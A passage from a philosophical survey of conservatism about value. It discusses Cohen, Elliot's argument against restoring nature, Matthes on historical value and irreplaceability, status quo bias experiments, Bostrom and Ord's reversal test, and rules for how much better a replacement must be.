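Quigley then asks why we shouldn't train ourselves out of getting attached, which is a version of the question Greaves put to Scheffler. His answer draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who was always ready to trade in her husband, her house and her friends would probably be miserable, even if every exchange were an improvement. We need to leave much of our lives alone to be content with them. Quigley admits that someone who kept calculating whether she would be happier accepting what she had would lose most of this benefit. He suggests that a sensible conservative often doesn't begin to compare until something has gone wrong enough, though she shouldn't pass up very large improvements.

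Of the proposals so far, this one best explains why the disposition to keep things is worth having. But the reason it gives for keeping the statue is about us rather than the statue. If a pill could make us perfectly content without any attachments, Quigley's main argument for conserving things would no longer apply, though he leaves room for the view that accepting the given is good in itself. He calls his account reductive and allows that, in principle, it might turn out that we should get rid of our conservatism.

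Stanhope (2021), in *Warrants to conserve*, locates the reason to preserve a thing in the thing itself. He finds traces of four answers in Cohen to the question of why we should not sacrifice existing valuable things. He rejects three and develops the fourth into what he calls a deflationary proposal. On this proposal, certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. The proposal involves only one sub-type of value. The town would justify keeping its statue by what the statue is like, without a further principle about existence, attachment or the statue's own good.

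The proposal resembles Scanlon's buck-passing account, and it has the advantage of allowing that some valuable things don't call for preservation. A bare pleasure, for example, might lack the properties that give us reason to preserve something. But a conservative who accepts the proposal has to say which properties warrant conservation, and why they don't equally warrant making new things that have them. If the statue's graceful outline is a reason to keep it, a sculptor could offer the town a more graceful one, though not one that has already stood in the square for three hundred years.

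## Historical origin as a source of value

If a statue is more valuable because it has stood in a square for three hundred years, even a perfect copy would be worth less, because no sculptor can give a new statue that history. The best-known argument of this kind is Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982), which is about landscapes.

### The restoration thesis

A company wants to mine beach sand for rutile, a titanium ore. It would have to strip the vegetation and destroy the dunes. Everyone, including the company, agrees that the dunes are valuable apart from any use people make of them. But the company promises to rebuild them afterwards, and says the loss of value will therefore be temporary. Elliot calls this the restoration thesis, the view that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now.

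He took the case from a real dispute about Fraser Island, off the coast of Queensland. Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that sand mining could resume there once the public knew more about the companies' reclamation work. An official inquiry disagreed, finding that successful replanting was irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area.

Elliot thinks restoration usually fails in practice, and that environmentalists should say so because this argument can persuade people with very different values. But he also asks whether they could still object if restoration worked perfectly, so he supposes that even a close inspection would never reveal the mining. The animals, the endangered species and the fine trees could come back, and in some sense so could the rock formations. If these were all that made the dunes valuable, nobody would have grounds for complaint once they returned.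 An environmentalist therefore needs to identify a valuable feature that engineers can't rebuild. Elliot proposes naturalness, roughly the state of being unmodified by human activity. It comes in degrees, and rebuilt dunes have much less of it than the originals, however similar they look.

He doesn't claim that this settles what to do. The lost value is one consideration among many, and the mine might still be justified.

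### The forgery comparison

An engineer might object that two landscapes alike down to the last grain of sand must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that only a thing's internal properties affect its value. He gives three examples in which origin seems to matter.

In the first example, he has a sculpture in his garden that is too fragile to move. The council wants to lay sewer pipes there, and its engineer promises to replace the sculpture with a replica that no expert could tell from the original. He would not accept the replica as full compensation, and the original's market price is only part of the reason.

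In the second, someone has promised him a Vermeer for his birthday. He is delighted with the painting until he learns that it is an exact replica of a Vermeer that no longer exists. In the third, he treasures a delicate carved object until he discovers that someone killed a person to get the bone for it. The carving hasn't changed, but he concludes that he was mistaken to value it as he did.

The last example is the most powerful but the least like replanting a dune. It shows that an object's origin can affect its value when the origin is a murder, and someone could accept that without caring whether an object is an original or a copy. The sculpture and the Vermeer are closer to the dunes, but they are works of art. We admire a Vermeer partly as Vermeer's achievement, and a copyist has not achieved the same thing, but the dunes are not anyone's achievement.

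Elliot sees this difficulty and agrees that we judge a painting by its maker's intentions, career and tradition, and that nature has no maker in this sense. But he argues that knowledge shapes our responses to landscapes too. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, a tall eucalypt, for its straight and evenly spaced trees. Then he learned that someone had planted it to replace a forest that had burned down, which explained why the trees were so uniform. He began to see the stand differently and to value it less than a forest that had grown by itself.

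This report is believable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the forest's origin from the effect of its appearance. Even spacing revealed that the forest was planted, and an ecologist might think less of so uniform a forest however it came about. A better test would use a planted forest as irregular as a wild one.

Another objection is that wilderness is already artificial, because it survives only where governments draw boundaries around it and keep out miners and trail bikes. Elliot answers that what matters is a forest's unbroken causal connection with its past. A park boundary protects that connection, whereas replanting happens after it has been broken. This gives a conservative a principled way to distinguish keeping a thing from making another just like it.

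### What a perfect copy lacks

Elliot argues that people can lose something of value even if nobody could ever tell the copy from the original. He gives three cases about John, who loves wilderness. In the first, a captor connects him to a machine that gives him the experience of a spectacular hike. In the second, the captor takes him blindfolded to a plastic forest, which he believes is real. In the third, John walks through a living forest on the site of an old strip mine. The original species have returned, and he thinks nobody has ever disturbed the place. According to Elliot, John gets less than he wants each time, although the restored forest has incomparably more value than the plastic one.

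The machine and the plastic trees are a good answer to anyone who thinks that only experiences matter. John wants there to be a forest, and there isn't one. The restored forest is a harder case because its trees are real and John is wrong only about their past. The objector can still ask why their past should matter. John has a false belief in all three cases, and this may account for much of our sympathy. Suppose a guide at the gate told him about the mine. He might be disappointed, but another hiker might enjoy the forest more for knowing that people had managed to bring it back.

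To say that the second hiker is missing something, Elliot needs a reason to value natural origin, not just evidence that John values it. He suggests that wild forests and rivers represent a world outside our dominion, whose existence doesn't depend on us. Caring about that is understandable, and no rebuilt forest can be as independent of us.

Natural origin doesn't seem to be worth much by itself, though. Diseases are natural, and so are the hurricanes that wreck good landscapes. Sometimes a human origin is better. *Robert Elliot, “Faking Nature”*, lecture notes on Elliot's article, compares a sand sculpture made by the wind with an identical one made by one's son. Elliot accepts that natural things need not be good, and that people may improve a barren landscape by transforming it. He claims only that naturalness can add to a landscape's value.

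He returned to the subject in a 1997 book, also called *Faking Nature*. According to Light's *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* (2009), Elliot understands natural origin as a "value-multiplying or intensifying" property that is not a value in itself. This deals with the barren landscape. If natural origin multiplies value by one and a half, dunes otherwise worth 10 are worth 15, but a wasteland worth nothing is still worth nothing. Taken literally, however, the multiplier has the same problem with bad things as Cohen's bias. It would make a natural plague worse than an identical one from a laboratory, while most people would say the laboratory plague is worse.

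### Restoration as repair

The book opens with the claim that the intrinsic value of wild nature obliges us to restore it as well as preserve it. This makes it hard to read the original article as an attack on all ecological restoration, as people sometimes have. The book also renames its target the "replacement thesis". But Elliot didn't give up his main claim. Alastair Gunn thought that people could restore a degraded environment to its full value as long as its distinctive species survived. Elliot (1994) replied that a restored environment still lacks the property of having evolved naturally.

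Many restorers think their work is worthwhile in its own right. Hettinger's *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature* quotes the writer Gary Nabhan, who praises restoration for letting people take part in healing the earth. Light argues that the forgery comparison is unfair to such people. He distinguishes malicious restoration, which serves as an excuse for doing damage, from benevolent restoration, which tries to remedy damage already done. A mining company that promises new dunes is like a forger, but volunteers who replant an abandoned mine are more like the conservators who repair paintings.

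Suppose the middle panel of a great three-panel painting is damaged, and a conservator repairs it. We wouldn't call the repaired panel a fake, and Light thinks the value belongs to the painting as a whole, which the repair helps maintain. Similarly, a replanted strip of forest can connect two wild areas and help their animals survive.

But some repairs do lose part of the original. In 1972 a man struck Michelangelo's *Pietà* fifteen times with a hammer, and the Vatican's restorers used a plaster cast to remake what they couldn't reattach. Light accepts the philosopher Mark Sagoff's view that the repaired statue no longer has the value it had as Michelangelo's work alone. Most ecological restoration also adds new parts, so he concedes that it can't recover everything. He is more hopeful about removing introduced plants or cleaning up pollution, because this allows natural processes to resume.

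Light also asks what would be wrong with pulling up the planted mountain ash and planting something slightly better. If a forest's value depended only on its natural origin, there would seem to be no reason to keep the planted one. But an older plantation may have become part of the surrounding country in a way that a new one has not. This matters for statues, which have no natural origin either but, like other things people make, can acquire a history that counts in favour of keeping them.

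None of this helps the mining company, whose dunes are still intact, because the prospect of a good repair is a reason to restore something already damaged but doesn't justify damaging it.

### Whether history makes a thing irreplaceable

People often say that relics and heirlooms are irreplaceable because of their history. Martin (1979) argued in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* that utilitarians can explain most appeals to irreplaceability, but can't justify preserving things that are irreplaceable because of their history or origin. If he is right, history gives the conservative a direct argument against maximising.

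In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) denies that historical value and irreplaceability necessarily go together. Every object has a unique history, even an umbrella in a shop, so a unique history can't be enough to make a thing irreplaceable in any important sense. He defines a thing as meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if no plausible substitute would be valuable *in the same way*.

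A difference in history therefore matters only if it affects how the thing is valuable. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers are authentic Van Meegerens, so we have to know what we are valuing a painting as before we can say that it has the wrong history. Matthes says that nobody has reason to care about a piece of lint that survived the Great Fire of London, even though its past is remarkable. He also imagines a man who mistakes differences between objects for differences in value, and so keeps everything he has ever handled because each item has its own history with him.

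Several things can also share the history that matters. Matthes borrows an example from Christopher Grau about Jimi Hendrix's guitars. Any of them will do if you just want a guitar that Hendrix played, but there may be no substitute if you want the one he played at Woodstock. Or suppose your grandfather's ring divides in two while you are holding it, so that both rings have the same past. You could accept either in place of the other, and you would still treasure the one you kept as your grandfather's ring. So a thing can have historical value without being irreplaceable. Conversely, the last umbrella in a world that could make no more would be irreplaceable, but people might still value it only for keeping off the rain.

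On this account, historical things are special because they connect us with a past we can't visit. The desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence, for example, connects us with eighteenth-century America because it was there. Matthes compares this to holding a moon rock after people have lost the ability to travel to the moon. If the town's statue is one of six that the same sculptor cast for neighbouring squares in the same year, the other five may offer much the same connection. The town would then lose less by melting its own, though it might still lose a good deal if the statue had also stood there during the town's own sieges and weddings.

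Matthes uses these distinctions against Cohen, who held that every existing thing with intrinsic value has particular value, whatever its history. Matthes first objects that Cohen has no principled reason to exclude useful things such as umbrellas. Two umbrellas are as distinct from each other as two statues are, so if being a particular bearer of value matters, it should matter for useful things too. Second, if a child steals the bunch of flowers you picked from a field of equally beautiful ones, you can pick another and have nothing to regret. Finally, some of the most irreplaceable things, such as antiquities, owe their value to their relation to the past rather than to their internal properties.

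The last complaint is the easiest to answer. Nebel points out that it seems to disappear if we read Cohen as talking about final value, which can depend on history. Cohen can also answer the umbrella example, because his vessel argument says that treating a thing as a mere means is a mistake only if the thing is not a mere means. The flowers example is harder for him to answer, but the child in it steals the flowers rather than destroying them. Matthes himself insists that whether you should accept a substitute is a different question from whether destroying the original would be bad. Two identical Warhol prints might be perfect substitutes, and burning one could still be very bad. His argument therefore weakens the claim that every valuable thing is irreplaceable more than the claim that there is some reason not to destroy valuable things.

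### Adding history to the total

In the original statue case, the 10 already included any value the statue's history had. Suppose instead that the statue would be worth 10 if someone had cast it yesterday, and that its history adds 5. The old statue is then worth 15, and the town can replace it with a new one worth 12. The town is 3 better off keeping the old statue, so a value-maximiser would keep it.

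The new statue can't cancel this 5 the way it cancelled the extra 3 that Bader considered, because it doesn't have three hundred years of history on its first day.

The 5 added for history gives the town a reason to keep its statue, but it doesn't support value conservatism, because it makes the old statue the more valuable of the two. As Sass observes, consequentialists can say the same about many of Cohen's own examples. The same is true of the dunes. If the originals are worth 15 and the rebuilt ones 10, a maximiser will agree with Elliot that restoration leaves a loss of 5, and will then ask whether the rutile is worth more than that. To test whether people have a conservative bias, we would have to include the value of the history first and then offer them something worth slightly more than the total, such as a new statue worth 16.

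Cohen distinguished valuing a thing for its history from valuing it as something valuable that already exists. In a passage that Matthes quotes, he says there is a reason not to destroy a picture for its pigment even if the artist painted it "only five minutes ago". The picture has hardly any history, so its history can't be the reason. Someone who would spare it only after it had hung in a gallery for a century is responding to its past, and so far doesn't need Cohen's principle.

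History can even favour replacement. Suppose the bone carving is worth 10 for its beauty, but the murder in its history takes away 8. A craftsman offers to make an equally beautiful wooden one, worth 10, if the owner gives up the original for burial. The original's past leaves it worth only 2, which is the main reason to accept the offer.

A thing's history also doesn't justify keeping it over every possible replacement. If the new statue were worth 20, it would be worth 5 more than the old one, even counting the old one's history. Calling the old statue irreplaceable wouldn't change this. In 1944 the English writer Harold Nicolson said he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant his sons' deaths, on the principle that the irreplaceable matters more than the replaceable. Matthes finds this distasteful, partly because it implies that Nicolson's sons were replaceable. It is also a bad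 inference, because calling a thing irreplaceable means that nothing else is valuable in the same way, which leaves open how valuable it is. A town that melts down its statue to get one worth 20 loses a connection with its past, but it may still have made the right choice.

A conservative could refuse to treat history as an amount, and say that a long past calls for protection in the way Raz thinks value calls for respect. A surplus of 5 would then not automatically settle the matter, but someone would still have to say how strong the claim to protection is. Scoville (2013), in *Historical Environmental Values*, finds a similar gap in three defences of the view that nature's value depends partly on its history. These defences need to make clearer which history matters, how it should guide decisions, and how important it is compared with properties such as complexity and diversity. The town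 has the same problem with its statue, since neither Elliot nor Matthes explains how to decide whether three hundred years in the square are worth 1, 5 or 50.

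## Value-maximising explanations and the charge of status quo bias

A maximiser can count other things besides history towards the value of what already exists. Sass shows how the same strategy covers many of Cohen's examples. Those examples are not evidence for value conservatism if maximisers can agree with Cohen about them.

The traditions of All Souls, for instance, may have final value and also raise morale among the fellows, in which case the reforms Cohen opposed could make the college worse overall. A constitution may have final value because it embodies a nation's ideals, and instrumental value because it brings good government. If a historic building becomes a fire hazard, a maximiser can add up its beauty, its history and its value to tourists, and compare the total with that of a cheaper and more comfortable replacement. Maximisers and conservatives both have a reason to keep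 the building that other reasons can outweigh, but only maximisers have a rule for deciding when they do.

Appealing to history doesn't explain why Cohen would also have spared the picture painted five minutes ago. In *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, Chappell (2008) reports a suggestion that would cover such cases too, made by a participant at an October 2008 workshop where Cohen discussed his view. The participant suggested that some feature must make it reasonable to prefer the less valuable thing, perhaps the fact that it exists or has some connection with us. On a buck-passing account of value, this feature would seem to give the thing extra value. Chappell thinks Cohen could resist by saying that value corresponds only to impersonal reasons, the kind a detached observer would share, and that our reason to favour an existing thing is not impersonal.

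Cohen may not need this defence. Bader pointed out that if the extra value comes from existing, the new statue will have it too. The maximiser therefore has to name something else that the replacement would lack.

### Giving up and passing up

Sass thinks this strategy leaves some judgements unexplained. Suppose a town could demolish its cathedral to make room for a theme park, which would bring in money and give the children something to do. Many people would keep the cathedral. But if the site were empty and the town could build either the park or a similar cathedral, the park might seem the better choice.

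Sass illustrates this pattern with numbers. The reason to preserve the cathedral has a weight of 98, and the reason to build one has a weight of 90. For the park, both reasons have a weight of 95. A town with a cathedral should then keep it, by 98 to 95, and a town with an empty site should build the park, by 95 to 90. If a thing's value corresponds to our reason to promote it, the park is more valuable by 5. If value corresponds to the average of the two reasons, the cathedral has a value of 94 and the park 95. In either case, the town with a cathedral has more reason to keep the less valuable thing. The cathedral would be more valuable only if value corresponded to our reasons to preserve alone, which Sass finds implausible.

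It is hard to show that people's judgements follow this pattern. Sass supposes that the future cathedral would eventually become as historic as the present one, and that zoning rules would delay the park until then. But the present cathedral would be historic throughout that wait and the future one would not, so a maximiser can prefer the present one for its extra centuries of historic value.

Tearing down a war memorial to build a theme park seems grossly disrespectful to the dead. If there were no memorial yet, the town might reasonably build the park and put up a smaller memorial. Sass explains the difference by appealing to recognition respect, which means giving a thing its due weight when we decide what to do. We respect a heritage by looking after what belongs to it, and producing as many future relics as possible wouldn't show it more respect. A consequentialist could count respect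 as one more good, but would then have to explain why we shouldn't promote it by manufacturing relics. The theory would also lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

Sass finds further support in what people regret. If a company knocks down an office to build a slightly better one, an executive who gets very emotional about the loss will worry his colleagues, even if the old office was enormously productive. But if a painter paints over a good picture to make a great one, it would be nasty to reproach an art lover for crying over the first. In both cases something similar and better replaces what was lost, and the office may have been very valuable too, so the amount of value doesn't explain why we judge the two reactions differently.

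A maximiser could answer that the two offices are valuable in the same way, whereas the good picture had qualities that the great one lacks. We can regret losing a distinctive kind of value even when we were right to give it up. A reader of Chappell's post objected to Cohen along these lines, and Chappell replied that the variety of values can't explain why giving something up differs from passing it up. You might choose a better-paid job over one that would bring you more friends, but refuse to give up a friend you already have for money. You might happily choose a Picasso over a Tintoretto if you owned neither, but find it hard to part with the Tintoretto once you had it.

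That is a good reply to the maximiser, but it also makes Cohen's view look more like a common mistake. Perhaps people overrate what they already have.

### Two histories

David O'Brien thinks Cohen's own cases don't favour conservatism over standard theories of value. In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, he argues that a different case, which he calls Mirrored Histories, favours conservatism over a wide range of non-conservative theories, at least for someone who shares Cohen's conservative attitude.

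An example that is not O'Brien's can show why it helps to compare two histories. In one, a bronze horse stands in the town square and a bronze lion exists only as drawings. In the other, the reverse is true. In both, the sculptor finished work last week, nobody is attached to either statue, and the town could melt the one it has and cast the other at no cost. Suppose you would keep the horse in the first history and the lion in the second. You can't be choosing the more valuable statue each time, since the horse can't be both better and worse than the lion. Nor can you be responding to a long past, because neither statue has one.

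People who don't share Cohen's attitude may not care which statue the town ends up with, and the pair of cases gives them no reason to change their minds. O'Brien doesn't treat his own case as conclusive either, because he says that reflecting on it suggests a different explanation of apparently conservative judgements. Choosing to keep whichever statue the town already has, horse or lion, is also very similar to what psychologists have observed with mugs and chocolate.

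### Mugs, chocolate and electricity

In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, students received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar for filling in a short questionnaire, and could then swap one for the other. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports that about 90 per cent kept what they had. The experimenters had assigned the rewards at random, so about half the students should have received the one they would otherwise have liked less. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, in which an item seems more desirable as soon as you own it.

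Bostrom and Ord doubt that this experiment shows anything irrational. The students may have quickly become fond of their mugs, and it is reasonable to keep what you are fond of. Cohen could say the same, since he thought personal attachment was a good reason to keep even an old eraser.

A survey of electricity customers in California is harder to explain this way, because hardly anyone loves an electricity tariff and nobody thinks one has final value. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and the researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper and less reliable service that the other group was used to. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own unreliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

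The general tendency seems to have held up. Bostrom and Ord say that further experiments ruled out many other explanations, such as the cost of switching and the effort of thinking, though psychologists don't fully understand what causes the tendency. Nebel (2015) writes in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that many experiments have confirmed it, "at least in certain kinds of situations". People even tend to prefer whichever colour of car an experimenter has arbitrarily labelled the status quo.

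One likely cause is that we mind losses more than we value equal gains. In one experiment, people chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but when they described it to another group as letting 400 die, only 22 per cent did. The town's choice can also be described either way, since melting the statue means losing one worth 10 and keeping it means forgoing one worth 12.

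*Against Conservatism About Value* uses this research against Cohen. Value conservatives recommend more or less what someone with status quo bias would do anyway. We would therefore expect people to have conservative intuitions even if conservatism were false, so these intuitions are poor evidence for it.

This is a serious objection, but a general bias towards the status quo doesn't explain why the intuitions are so selective. If it did, we would expect people to regret losing the old office as well as the old painting. Participants at the 2008 workshop thought of other cases where the intuition is weak. Replacing one rosebush in your garden with another just as beautiful seems harmless, while replacing the whole garden seems a greater loss. Nor do we feel much regret if God replaces valuable things with better ones so far away that light from them can't reach us.

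The last case is awkward for Cohen too, since those distant things exist and are valuable. It suggests we care about some connection with a thing, not just its existence. But Chappell finds it repugnant to release a mutation virus into a lake that has been under Antarctic ice for millennia, even if the virus would make the lake's unique organisms more interesting. We have had no connection with that lake, unless interfering with it creates one. The change seems less bad if God makes it before anyone discovers the lake.

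Chappell also doubts that Cohen would object to time travellers who arranged for something better to exist in the first place. Parents might object if the change meant losing their children, but Cohen had no general preference for the way history actually went.

Earlier that year, Chappell had suggested a kinder way to explain away some of these intuitions. We wouldn't want a world where we had even better relationships with completely different people, and Chappell thought this might only show that love distorts our preferences in ways that are fortunate but not strictly rational. This is hard to believe about love for one's children, and it doesn't explain why anyone would want to protect the lake, which nobody loves.

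### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias in particular judgements. Their main example is a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would raise human intelligence. Some critics think the results would be bad overall, because cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. Most would say no. They must then believe that our present intelligence is a local optimum, which means that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Very few of the levels we might have had can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if ours were one. If critics fail to explain the coincidence, we have reason to suspect that they are biased.

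People can sometimes explain why keeping things as they are is best. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. The metric system may be better than the American one, but switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord think such explanations fail for intelligence. Large brains were a burden for our ancestors, who were often short of food, but are much less of one for us. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, but only once, and the benefits would last.

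Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with remaining worries about drawbacks and risks. Suppose a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists develop a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. It seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Almost nobody would think they should poison the water to prevent this. Leaving the water alone has much the same consequences as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so if it is good to leave the water alone, enhancement should be good too.

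A conservative about statues can pass the simple reversal test. He objects to replacing a statue worth 10 with one worth 12 or with one worth 8. His reason is that either change would destroy the existing statue, so he doesn't have to think that 10 is the best value for a statue to have.

We can also apply the double test to the town. Suppose dirty air dulls the statue, lowering its value from 10 to 8, and the town gilds it to restore its value to 10. When the air later clears, the gilded statue is worth 12. Nobody would want to scrape off the gilding, so it would have been good to gild the statue in the first place. A conservative can agree, because the town has the same statue throughout. We can't construct a similar case for melting, because cleaner air would not bring back a statue that the town had melted.

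Raising intelligence is more like gilding than melting, because the same people live through the change. Bostrom and Ord allow that a radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. But they point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and that we don't think this is bad for them.

Cohen believed that the test didn't apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord say that they ask only whether the long-term consequences of enhancement would be good, and leave open whether there are other moral constraints. Nebel thinks Cohen dismissed the test too quickly. He imagines that you could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Two deaths are normally worse than one, but taking the lifebuoy would be wrong, and Nebel thinks this may make the outcome worse overall. Likewise, if we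 have reason to preserve valuable things, that may make an outcome in which we preserve them better. Cohen's principle can therefore affect how good the consequences are, even though it isn't a principle about promoting good consequences.

If so, a conservative can answer the simple reversal test about intelligence as well. Either raising or lowering intelligence would damage our existing ways of life and our culture's understanding of itself, which counts against both changes. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reasons in favour of enhancement may be stronger.

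This answer works less well against the double test. By the time the chemical disappears, people have been living at their present level of intelligence for years, and becoming more intelligent would disturb their ways of life too. By the same argument, they have some reason to keep the water poisoned. A conservative could say that this reason is tiny compared with the wrong of poisoning people. Or he could say that we should cherish people and not their level of intelligence, but then he would lose his answer to the simple test.

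The reversal tests have most force against someone who thinks the present amount of something is best, and very little against someone who thinks we shouldn't destroy a particular statue. But the second person could still be biased, since a bias towards the status quo might lead someone to say either that 10 is the ideal value for a statue or that this statue deserves our loyalty. The experiments give us some reason to distrust both judgements.

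### Can it be rational to favour the status quo?

Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the preference is irrational, though many economists assume it is. They also tend to hold a subjective theory of rationality, on which nothing is worth preferring in itself and we can criticise a preference only by appealing to the person's other preferences or what she would prefer under better conditions. Nebel argues that someone who holds such a theory has no good way to condemn the bias.

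A subjectivist could say that a fully informed person would not prefer the status quo. But in many of the experiments, the subjects don't seem to lack any fact that would change their minds. The subjectivist could stipulate that an ideally rational person ignores which option is the status quo, but that assumes what he was supposed to show.

A subjectivist could also call the bias arbitrary. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. His preference seems arbitrary because pain on a Tuesday is just as bad. But a subjectivist can't give this explanation, because he denies that pain itself gives us reason to avoid it. Perhaps he could call a preference arbitrary when it depends on an artificial category, such as things that are green if observed before the year 3000 and blue if observed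 afterwards. Nebel replies that negative charge is a natural category, but spending your life counting negatively charged particles without even enjoying it would still seem arbitrary. The category "what exists now" is also no more artificial than "what is good for me".

Nebel then imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with every sign reversed and every driver's memories adjusted. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to refuse just because the British already drive on the left. The best explanation seems to be that there is nothing especially good about driving on the left. But this is an objective claim about what is worth preferring. If we allow such claims, Cohen can also claim that a valuable statue is worth keeping.

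On an objective theory, it can be rational to favour the status quo when doing so protects something valuable, but being the status quo is not itself a reason to keep something. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with one that had done much better in blind taste tests, and Americans objected so strongly that the company brought the old one back. Nebel thinks Cohen's principle doesn't support the objectors, because the original drink wasn't valuable for its own sake, though he allows that some people might regard it as part of their culture.

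Cohen's principle also explains why it makes sense to keep the horse in one history and the lion in the other. These choices are consistent if our preferences depend on our starting point, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed, because then nobody prefers each animal to the other at the same time. Nebel sees a danger in allowing preferences to depend on starting points, because oppressed people sometimes come to prefer their oppression. He answers that a woman who is dominated has reason to object to it however used to it she is, and that Cohen's principle applies only to valuable things.

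Nebel shows that some of what economists call bias is a proper response to value if Cohen is right, but he doesn't claim to have given a new argument for conservatism. The same judgements may be mistakes if Cohen is wrong, and neither the experiments nor Nebel's reply to the subjectivists settles whether they are. Chappell mentions that Peter Singer, a utilitarian, doubts that these intuitions show anything beyond contingent human biases. Chappell replies that Cohen has more than intuitions about cases, because the claim that valuable things are worth cherishing as the particular things they are is attractive in its own right.

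That claim gives conservatives some independent support, but it doesn't establish a reason to refuse a better replacement, because the town could cherish its statue and still melt it with regret. To show that there is such a reason, conservatives have to rely on intuitions, and the experiments are a good reason to trust these less when the object is a statue that nobody loves. The case for sparing people is stronger, because we can say that dying would be bad for them without relying on any preference for what already exists.

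Even someone who accepts Cohen's principle should take status quo bias into account. Nebel warns that the bias may lead us to give the principle too much weight, or to use it as a rationalisation, especially when the status quo includes injustice. If the town's council feels that its reason to keep the statue outweighs a gain of 3, the reason may well be weaker than it feels, but psychologists can't tell the council how much weaker.

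## How much better a replacement must be

Cohen gives the council only a rough idea of how strong its reason is. The passage Nebel quotes is about a statue that is "merely somewhat better". In a line Sass quotes, Cohen says conservatives don't replace valuable things, "even (within limits) by something more valuable". He also called conservatism an "expensive taste", because conservatives give up value to keep things that have it, but he didn't say how much they should be willing to give up.

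Cohen deliberately did not say how much better a replacement must be. In the 2007 draft, he asked readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. He wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients belong in a cake than about their proportions. Harry objected that the relative value of two things is surely a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when they have to act. In a comment on Harry's post, Hurka defended a weaker version of Cohen's position. He said that philosophers do argue about how equality weighs against utility in general, and can rule out a cake that is 99 per cent sugar. But he thought they may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons, and perhaps worse.

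Hurka is probably right about exact comparisons, but the town is asking a much rougher question: whether a gain of 2 is enough to justify melting a statue worth 10, or whether the gain would have to be 20 or 200. Gains as small as those Sass considers (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) are easy to turn down. Almost everyone would accept the replacement if the gain were large enough, and a conservative should have something to say about how large that is.

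### Three simple rules

A conservative town could follow one of three rules. Under a *fixed margin*, it replaces a thing only if the gain exceeds some amount, *b*. Under a *proportional margin*, it replaces a thing only if the new one is worth more than *k* times as much as the old one. Under an *absolute bar*, it never replaces a thing, however good the new one is. The table uses *b* = 3 and *k* = 1.3 only as illustrations.

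| Value of the existing thing | Fixed margin | Proportional margin | Absolute bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace for more than 4 | Replace for more than 1.3 | Never replace |
| 10 | Replace for more than 13 | Replace for more than 13 | Never replace |
| 100 | Replace for more than 103 | Replace for more than 130 | Never replace |

The two margins give the same result for the statue worth 10 but different results for the trinket and the masterpiece. With a fixed margin, the town would keep a trinket rather than accept anything less than four times as good, but would give up a masterpiece for one just over 3 per cent better. A proportional margin protects the masterpiece more but gives the trinket almost no protection.

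Bader writes the condition for replacing *x* with *y* as *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is the extra value *x* has because it exists. He asks how Δ depends on *x*, which matters even when nobody is creating anything. Suppose a town can save either one painting worth 10 or three worth 3 each from a flood. A maximiser saves the one, because 10 is more than 9. If every existing painting gets an extra 3, the single painting counts for 13 and the three count for 18, so the town should save the three.

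The bias can also favour a few great things over many lesser ones. Suppose the extra is a tenth of the square of a thing's value. A painting worth 10 then counts for 20, and three paintings worth 4 each count for 16.8 in total, so the town should save the single painting even though the three are worth 12 together. A proportional margin avoids both results because it multiplies everything by the same factor, which leaves the maximiser's ranking unchanged.

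Margins also produce odd results when more than one replacement is possible. Suppose a town has a statue worth 10, its neighbour has one worth 12, and a sculptor offers to recast either as a statue worth 14. With a fixed margin of 3, the town accepts because it gains 4, and the neighbour refuses because it would gain only 2. The neighbour then has the worse statue, although it began with the better one. The proportional margin has the same result, since 1.3 times 12 is 15.6, which is more than 14.

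A conservative can accept this. The neighbour has destroyed nothing, and its people may have loved their statue for generations. But Bader describes a case that is harder to accept. Suppose the town could melt its statue worth 10 and cast a new one worth either 12 or 14. It should cast the 14, but it casts the 12. This is a mistake, because a gain of 2 doesn't justify melting the old statue, and a better design was available. Yet once the 12 exists, replacing it with the 14 would gain only 2, so the town should keep it. Bader observes that, in retrospect, the town doesn't seem to have made any mistake that it now needs to correct.

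The town could avoid this if the margin depended on attachment or history, because a statue cast last week has little of either. It could then melt the 12 and cast the 14 without much regret. This fits what Pugh and colleagues judge about Michelangelo, that he could replace his new Eve far more readily than his *David*. But it means giving up Cohen's claim that being an existing valuable thing is enough.

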